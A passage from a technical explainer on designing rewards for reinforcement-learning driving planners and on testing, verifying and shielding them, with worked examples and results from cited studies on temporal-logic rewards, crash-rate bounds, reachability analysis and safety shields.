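Averaging over drives causes the same problem, which this fix doesn't prevent. A planner with a robustness of 20 in a tenth of its drives and −1 in the rest averages 1.1, slightly more than a planner that gets 1 every time, yet it violates the requirement in 90 percent of its drives. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, give this as their reason for maximizing the probability of success instead of the average robustness. Capping the value at 1 would also reverse the ranking in this example.

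Mixed units are another difficulty. The example compares values in meters, but if a requirement combines a gap in meters with a headway in seconds, its robustness is the smaller of two numbers with different units. Rescaling one of them doesn't change the sign of the robustness, but it can change which part determines the value, so the designer is again choosing something like a weight.

Bozkurt and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. The controlled object had to visit one region and then another while staying within safe limits. In a harder version, it also had to return to the center within 30 steps of each visit. Some policies learned from an automaton with clocks. Others received the robustness as their reward at every step and used either a record of recent measurements or a network with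 memory. All were trained with PPO.

On the easier version, the automaton policies quickly reached 100 percent success and beat the others on four of the five tasks. On the harder version, the robustness policies did much worse, while the automaton policies stayed at or near the optimum. This fits the argument against summing robustness, but the automaton also gave its policies a better record of which parts of the task remained, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. An automaton that used only true-or-false conditions succeeded almost as often as one that took margins into account, though usually by smaller margins.

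Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the requirement with certainty. But no policy can reach that maximum for a maneuver that takes time, because the proof requires a full reward from the first step and the car isn't in an accepting state until it has finished. With a reward of 0.01 per accepting step, a car that always succeeds after 100 steps gets a return of 0.99 under the discounting in their theory, but 0.37 under the single discount factor of 0.99 from their experiments. A designer who sees 0.37 can't tell whether the planner always succeeds after 100 steps or succeeds less often but sooner.

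### A highway planner with separate requirements

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use separate formulas for training and evaluation. One of their experiments uses highway-env, a simple driving simulator in which the planner changes lanes, speeds up, slows down or does nothing. They wanted the planner to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane, but these goals often conflict.

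The reward machine reacts to short formulas that cover at most 10 steps, while the evaluation formulas cover 100:

| Purpose | Formula in words |
|---|---|
| Reward | A vehicle is in front and too close |
| Reward | This has been true for 10 steps |
| Reward | The car has been at or below 25 m/s for 10 steps |
| Reward | The car has been out of the right lane for 10 steps |
| Evaluation | At some point, the car stays above 25 m/s for 15 steps |
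| Evaluation | At some point, the car stays in the right lane for 15 steps |

The researchers used short formulas for the reward because the robustness of a long formula gives little information until the episode is nearly over. After every 100,000 training steps, they ran 100 test episodes and checked all the formulas. Performance improved with every set of rewards and penalties they tried. Lowering the value attached to staying out of the right lane raised the share of episodes that met the right-lane requirement. Total returns could not have shown this, because changing the value also changes the scale of the return.

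Designers need to write the evaluation formulas as carefully as the reward. A car that drives fast for 15 steps and crawls for the other 85 satisfies the speed requirement, so a high success rate on this formula is weak evidence of sustained speed.

In the same researchers' experiment with a pole on a cart, a reward machine could still reward an unfinished task. The cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there, without dropping the pole. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart reached A and 10 in B. Some trained policies stopped at A and received about 800 per episode, while successful ones received about 3,000. In most episodes of the policies that stopped at A, the cart never reached B, though a designer who saw only the return of 800 might have taken it for partial success at every stage.

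The researchers wrote a formula that detects when the cart stays on the left side for 300 steps, and ended the episode whenever the formula became true. All 10 training runs then reached about 3,000. In the left turn, ending the episode when the car drives past the junction would similarly keep it from collecting the speed reward for the rest of the 20 seconds.

### Learning when only the finished task pays

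A reward given only in accepting states has the weakness of every sparse reward, and longer sequences of required steps make it worse. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measured this on a 100-square grid, where an agent that sometimes slips had to visit three places in order. Unlike PPO, their algorithm learns a model of the grid and plans with it.

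The basic reward paid only for completing the sequence. The researchers added a smaller reward for each new automaton state on the way:

| Reward | Success after 75 episodes | Episodes until training converged |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sequence only | 5.67% | 175 |
| With rewards for intermediate states | 99.81% | 75 |

Without the shaping reward, the agent had learned almost nothing after 75 episodes, but it eventually reached a similar success rate. Shaping made learning a little more than twice as fast. The large gap in success appears because the two agents were compared just after the shaped one converged. In dense traffic, an untrained car may crash before completing the first stage, so learning without shaping could take much longer.

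Hau and Abate use the formula for potential-based shaping and state that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but their potential depends on which intermediate states the agent has already visited. As their algorithm is written, a state loses its potential right after the first visit, so the agent appears to keep the shaping reward instead of having it subtracted at the next step. The usual guarantee doesn't cover this unless the potential takes the list of visited states as an input and the program uses the same potential when the agent enters a state as when it leaves.

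Another option is to make the requirement more detailed. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, observe that a formula can be logically correct and still give a learner too little guidance. Their program, AutoSpec, finds the stage at which a trained policy fails too often and tries four kinds of change. It can shrink a target or safe region, add a waypoint, exclude starting points from which the agent failed, or open an alternative route. In one example with nine rooms, the middle region contained a trap the agent couldn't escape, and AutoSpec removed the trap from the target.

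Every trajectory that satisfies the refined requirement also satisfies the original, so a success rate of 95 percent on the refined version means at least 95 percent on the original. But a trajectory can fail the refined requirement and still satisfy the original. For example, if the refined requirement for a left turn adds a waypoint in the middle of the junction, a car that takes a safe but wider path will miss it. The designer should therefore train on the refined version but log how often the planner satisfies the original.

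## Testing and proving properties of the trained policy

A log of test drives might show that a planner completed 90 percent of its turns and never crashed. The absence of crashes is harder to interpret than the completion rate, because a planner that crashes on average once in 10,000 turns will usually get through 1,000 turns without a crash.

### Drives without a crash

A planner that crashes with probability $p$ per drive has probability $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ independent drives without a crash. That probability drops to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. After $n$ drives without a crash, the designer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the crash probability is below $3/n$.

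To show that fewer than one left turn in a million ends in a crash, the planner must complete about three million left turns without crashing. If it crashes once, the upper bound on its crash rate after $n$ turns rises from $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so the test needs 4.7 million turns. Three million turns of 100 steps would take about 17 minutes at PufferDrive's speed and more than three months on the much slower nuPlan.

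*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* reports no collisions in 10,000 simulations of its intersection planner. That result alone is consistent with a collision rate of up to 3 in 10,000. The planner chose only among actions that a model checker had approved, with a required safety probability of 0.9999. That allows one failure in 10,000, and 10,000 simulations are too few to confirm a failure rate that low.

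The $3/n$ rule assumes that the drives are independent. Running one scene 1,000 times with different random choices by the policy mostly repeats the same traffic. Choosing among planners by their test results also makes the rule less reliable. Suppose a designer tests ten versions that each crash once per million turns on average. Each version has a 5 percent chance of getting through three million turns without a crash, so there is a 40 percent chance that at least one does. The designer should choose a planner on one set of scenes and test it on a fresh set.

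The bound also holds only for the traffic in the simulator. Testing a self-play planner among copies of itself, however many drives are run, does not measure how often it would crash among unfamiliar drivers.

The calculation is the same for every reward, but some outcomes are much easier to measure than crashes. If the time spent in hard acceleration has a standard deviation of one second between drives, 400 drives are enough to estimate its average to within 0.1 seconds. Near misses are more common than crashes, so comparing two planners on them takes fewer drives. But if the reward penalized short times to collision, the planner was trained on that measure, so a good result on it is weaker evidence of a low crash rate.

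### Making danger more common in tests

Importance sampling can get more information from each test by making dangerous traffic more common and correcting for this afterward. Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 is speeding, and the planner crashes in 1 percent of encounters with speeding drivers and in no others. It then crashes in one encounter in a million.

If the simulator makes half of the oncoming drivers speed, the planner crashes about 50 times in 10,000 drives. Speeding is now 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, and the estimated crash rate is again one in a million drives. Ordinary testing would need 50 million drives to produce 50 crashes. Feng and colleagues trained their crash-seeking vehicles for this kind of testing.

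The estimate depends on knowing how common speeding is. If one driver in 1,000 speeds, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The test also provides little evidence about other dangers. The 5,000 drives without a speeding driver only put an upper limit of 3 in 5,000 on the crash rate in ordinary encounters, which is 600 times the estimate.

Falsification searches for any drive that violates a requirement, without estimating probabilities. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as effective at finding bugs, but a failed search doesn't prove that no violation exists. The designer can use the reward to decide where to start. For example, if a hand calculation shows that driving past the turn and crashing late earns a higher return than waiting, the designer can search for that drive first.

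### Proving what the network will do

Neural-network verification covers every input in a range, including those that no test happened to contain. A toy network for the left turn shows how it works. Its only input is the time $t$, in seconds, until the next oncoming car reaches the junction, and it calculates

$$\text{score}=\max(0,\,t-1)-\max(0,\,t-2)+\max(0,\,t-4)$$

The car goes if the score is above 1.5, which happens when $t$ is above 4.5. The designer wants a proof that the car never goes when $t$ is between 2 and 3.

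Over that range, the first part of the score lies between 1 and 2, the second between 0 and 1, and the third is 0. The simplest method combines these ranges and concludes that the score lies between 0 and 2. This range includes values above 1.5, so the proof fails, even though the true score is exactly 1 throughout. The method combined the first part at $t=3$ with the second part at $t=2$, but $t$ can't have both values at once.

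Splitting the range at 2.5 solves the problem. In each half, the calculated score lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the car never goes. Verification programs split ranges automatically, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input range once gives two pieces for this network and $2^{1848}$ for a policy with PufferDrive's 1,848 inputs. Practical programs choose which ranges to split and calculate tighter bounds, which helps, but the worst case is still exponential.

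*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and considers it the most mature approach. Its comparison uses small fully connected networks for tasks such as avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. For one aircraft network, finding every input that leads to an unsafe action took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found about 90 percent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent.

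A designer can use such a map of unsafe inputs to decide where to collect more training data. But a step-wise proof covers one decision at a time, and Marzari and colleagues warn that small errors can still add up to an unsafe drive.

### From actions to positions

Reachability analysis starts with a range of positions and speeds, uses bounds on the network's output to find the possible accelerations, and calculates all positions and speeds the car could have one step later. These become the inputs for the next step. If the calculated set never touches an obstacle, no drive from the starting range can hit one.

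The ranges tend to grow. Suppose a car's position is known to within 0.5 meters and its speed is between 5 and 5.2 m/s. If the verifier can only establish that the acceleration stays between −1 and 1 m/s², then after 50 steps of 0.1 seconds the speed could be anything from 0 to 10.2 m/s, and the possible positions span 26 meters, enough to cover a whole junction even if the real car always stops at the line.

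*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists VNN-COMP as the competition for proofs about networks alone and ARCH-COMP as the one for proofs about networks that control a moving system. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the nine ARCH-COMP benchmarks from 2025. One is a cruise control that has to keep its distance when the car ahead brakes abruptly. Its network has five layers of 20 units and five inputs, two of which are constants. Another benchmark's network has three hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 units.

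The time spans are also short. The cruise-control benchmark covers the five seconds after the lead car brakes, and the examples in *ReachNN* (2019) lasted at most seven seconds. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues still list long horizons and rare events as open problems, and they found no standard benchmark for closed-loop proofs about reinforcement-learning policies. Transformers, the network design behind many recent planners, are even harder to verify because their attention layers violate the assumptions of most verification methods.

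A proof can cover longer drives if it relies on a rule instead of tracking every position of the car. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) first proves that a car following another never hits it if its controller obeys certain limits on acceleration. It then turns those limits into a formula that a program can check for each decision of a trained network, which chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. Each allowed decision leaves the car with a safe gap for the next one, so the proof isn't limited to a few seconds. The approach requires a model simple enough for such a rule, here one lane with one car ahead.

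The reward affects these proofs mainly through how much clearance the policy leaves. If the calculated range of positions is a meter too wide, a planner that clears other cars by half a meter will fail the check even if it never crashes, while one that stays three meters away can pass. A continuous distance term should therefore make proofs easier than a collision penalty alone, although none of these studies compares the two.

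### Shields and fallback maneuvers

A designer can use a shield to check each action during the drive instead of proving anything about the network. The shield checks whether the action is safe in the current situation, regardless of how the policy chose it. Krasowski (2024) favors such checks because rewards and constraints make a planner safe only on average, with no guarantee in situations unlike its training.

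*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of shield. The first replaces an unsafe action, the second shifts it to the nearest safe one, and the third, called masking, removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy gives going, creeping and waiting probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 percent and going is unsafe, masking changes the probabilities to 0, 40 and 60 percent.

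The difficult part is deciding which actions are safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) calculate every area each surrounding vehicle could occupy, given its physical limits and some traffic rules. For each possible action, the shield plans a trajectory of up to 2.7 seconds and adds maximum braking at the end. The action passes only if this whole trajectory avoids the predicted areas and ends in a state from which the car can remain safe. If no action passes, a cruise control with its own safety proof takes over.

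The researchers used PPO to train some policies with the shield and some without it on recorded German highway traffic, then tested both kinds with and without the shield. They did not count collisions that other vehicles caused.

| Shield in training | Shield in testing | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| yes | yes | 0.0% | 75–88% |
| no | yes | 0.0% | 87% |
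| yes | no | 23–27% | far fewer than without a shield in training |

The ranges cover two network designs. The shield prevented every collision that the planner would have caused, at the price of reaching fewer goals.

Safe driving in this sense can still frighten passengers. In the highway study, the reward's safe distance at speeds $v_f$ for the following car and $v_l$ for the leading car is

$$d=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2\times 11.5}+0.32\,v_f$$

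Here the maximum braking is 11.5 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.32 seconds. If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the formula gives a distance of 9.6 meters, which most passengers would consider tailgating. The formula also assumes that both cars can brake harder than 1 g. If the following car drives at 30 m/s and the leading car at 25 m/s, the required distance is 22 meters. At the same speeds on a wet road where both cars can brake at only 5 m/s², it is 37 meters.

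### Shields at junctions

Junctions are harder because other cars can cross the planner's path. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extended the shield to recorded traffic at three junctions in Aachen. The car may enter only if no other vehicle could reach the shared area while the car is there. The fallback is to brake to a stop or to accelerate out of the junction and then stop, since stopping halfway through a turn can cause a crash.

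The table gives the share of test scenes in which the planner reached its goal, with the share of collisions it caused in parentheses. The partial shield checked only the car's own lane and lane changes.

| Junction | No shield | Partial shield | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9% (4.1%) | 75.8% (1.9%) | 29.9% (0.0%) |
| Frankenburg | 44.4% (7.2%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 25.3% (0.0%) |
| Heckstraße | 75.0% (1.4%) | 71.2% (2.4%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

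The full shield again prevented every collision the planner would have caused, but the planner now reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. The test set contained about 1,450 scenes, so the test results alone show only that the collision rate is below about 0.2 percent. The proof gives a much stronger guarantee if its assumptions hold.

Those assumptions also explain the lost goals. An oncoming car 60 meters from the junction, driving at a constant 14 m/s, arrives in 4.3 seconds, which leaves time for a turn that takes four. If the prediction includes acceleration of up to 8 m/s², the limit in the Aachen study, the car could arrive in 2.5 seconds, too soon for the turn, although by then it would be driving at 122 km/h.

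Adding traffic rules to the prediction makes the planner less conservative. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) predicts only acceptable behavior and includes road users who might be hidden from view. If the prediction is based on nobody speeding, the planner can turn in front of the car 60 meters away, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who does speed. Many shields are designed with this limitation and guarantee only that the planner won't be at fault.

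The Aachen experiments also simplified the problem by leaving out pedestrians and cyclists, assuming perfect detection, and dropping a fourth junction where the shielded car mostly stopped because the shield didn't account for traffic signs and lights. Gu's simulations showed that a shield also needs sufficiently frequent and accurate measurements.

### What a shield does to learning

With a shield, the planner no longer has to learn from the reward to avoid crashes. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* needed to reward only efficiency, because even random choices among the actions the shield allowed caused no collisions. The shielded planner also reached combinations of safety and speed that the researchers couldn't reach by changing the collision penalty. Gu notes that the collision rule in the reward automaton becomes unnecessary once a shield prevents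 all collisions.

This also removes the variance problem of a rare, very large penalty, because the designer can replace C with a small penalty for each action the shield corrects. These corrections are common early in training, so the planner can learn from them.

Some penalty of this kind is useful because a shield can hide the policy's mistakes from the training algorithm. Suppose the policy chooses to go, the shield makes the car wait, and the car later completes the turn. The algorithm may then credit the success to the choice to go, and the policy will keep making that choice.

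Krasowski and colleagues compared several ways of handling this on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five training algorithm variants and ten runs of each. A penalty for interventions gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions, whether the shield replaced actions or shifted them. The average reward was also higher than that of the unshielded planners, which still had safety violations at the end of training. These are simple control tasks, so the size of the benefit may differ in driving.

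The Aachen reward contains such a penalty, subtracting 10 whenever no regular action passes the check. It also adds 50 for reaching the goal and subtracts 50 for a collision, though the collision term should rarely matter with the full shield. A reward for progress and comfort alone could produce unpleasant driving, because it would not penalize the planner for getting so close to other cars that the shield has to brake. Comfort and headway terms therefore remain useful.

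A planner can also come to depend on its shield. In the highway study, the policies that crashed in 23 to 27 percent of tests without the shield had not learned to avoid dangerous situations because they had never experienced them in training. If a sensor error or a wrong assumption disables the shield on the road, such a planner is much more dangerous than one that learned from crashes.

Training with the shield needed a third as many steps but took 16 times as long, because the shield had to check every possible action. For a planner that learns in simulation, it therefore seems better to train without the shield, keep the collision penalty, and add the shield for driving. On the highway, a planner trained and run this way had no collisions and reached as many goals as the best policy trained with the shield. The collision penalty then only has to produce a reasonably careful planner, since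 the shield handles the rare cases where the planner would choose an unsafe action.

### Does comfort make a policy easier to verify?

Comfort terms might help verification by making the policy smoother. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) defines smoothness by a number $K$, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the action can change when the input changes:

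$$|\pi(x_1)-\pi(x_2)|\le K\,|x_1-x_2|$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the action for input $x$. Suppose the input is the gap to the car ahead, known only to lie within a 2-meter range. If $K$ is 0.5 m/s² per meter, the possible accelerations differ by at most 1 m/s². If $K$ is 5, they can differ by up to 10 m/s², enough to range from hard braking to accelerating. A smoother policy therefore keeps the calculated positions in a narrower range.

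*ReachNN* provides direct evidence for this last step. The researchers started with a network that balanced a pendulum on a cart and calculated an upper limit of 874.5 on its Lipschitz constant. They then trained a second network to copy it while penalizing a large constant, which reduced the limit to 14.7. The copy controlled the pendulum about as well. The calculated ranges for the original network became too wide to be useful at the tenth step of a 25-step test, while those for the copy stayed much tighter. The copy also had a different architecture, so smoothness may not explain the whole improvement.

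But that experiment penalized the network's constant $K$ directly rather than rewarding a comfortable ride. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides the closest link to comfort, explaining that penalizing changes between successive actions also tends to lower $K$. A comfort reward has a similar aim but applies only to situations that occur in training. On an open road, a policy can drive at constant speed and earn full comfort rewards even if its network would react abruptly to a slightly different input, which a verifier also has to cover.

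Smoothness can also conflict with the task. In *Verification in the Loop* (2021), the cruise control first has to brake to avoid danger and then accelerate toward its goal, which requires a relatively large constant. The paper therefore trains a network for the braking and uses a simple linear controller for the acceleration. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) still describes balancing smoothness against the range of possible behavior as a challenge. Limiting $K$ separately in each input region can help, because a car could then react gently on an open road and sharply near a pedestrian.

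No published experiment appears to train the same driving planner with and without a comfort term and then compare how much a verifier can prove about each. Comfort terms plausibly help a little, but a designer who wants proofs should change the training method rather than rely on comfort terms. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains on whole ranges of inputs at once, and verifiers could then prove properties of the resulting controllers under large input errors. Training on deliberately chosen bad inputs protected controllers only against the kind of attack used to choose those inputs.

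### The strongest evidence for each requirement

The table applies to planners that are too large for a closed-loop proof, as most current driving planners are. Its limiter is a simple shield that removes actions above a fixed speed or acceleration.

| Requirement | Strongest evidence obtainable | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cause no collision | A proof before each action that a safe fallback exists | Correct detection and braking limits, and other road users who stay within the predicted behavior |
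| Keep all collisions rare, whoever causes them | An upper bound of about $3/n$ after $n$ drives without a crash | Independent drives and realistic traffic |
| Complete the turn within 20 seconds | A measured completion rate, accurate to within one percentage point after 10,000 drives | Realistic traffic, with the shield switched on |
| Obey the speed limit | A proof that the limiter removes every action that would exceed it | Correct speed measurements and map data |
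| Stay below 3 m/s² in ordinary driving | The same kind of proof for acceleration, plus a measured rate of emergency braking | A fallback that may still brake harder |
| Give passengers a comfortable ride | Passengers' ratings and whether they use the service again | Honest answers and a representative group of passengers |
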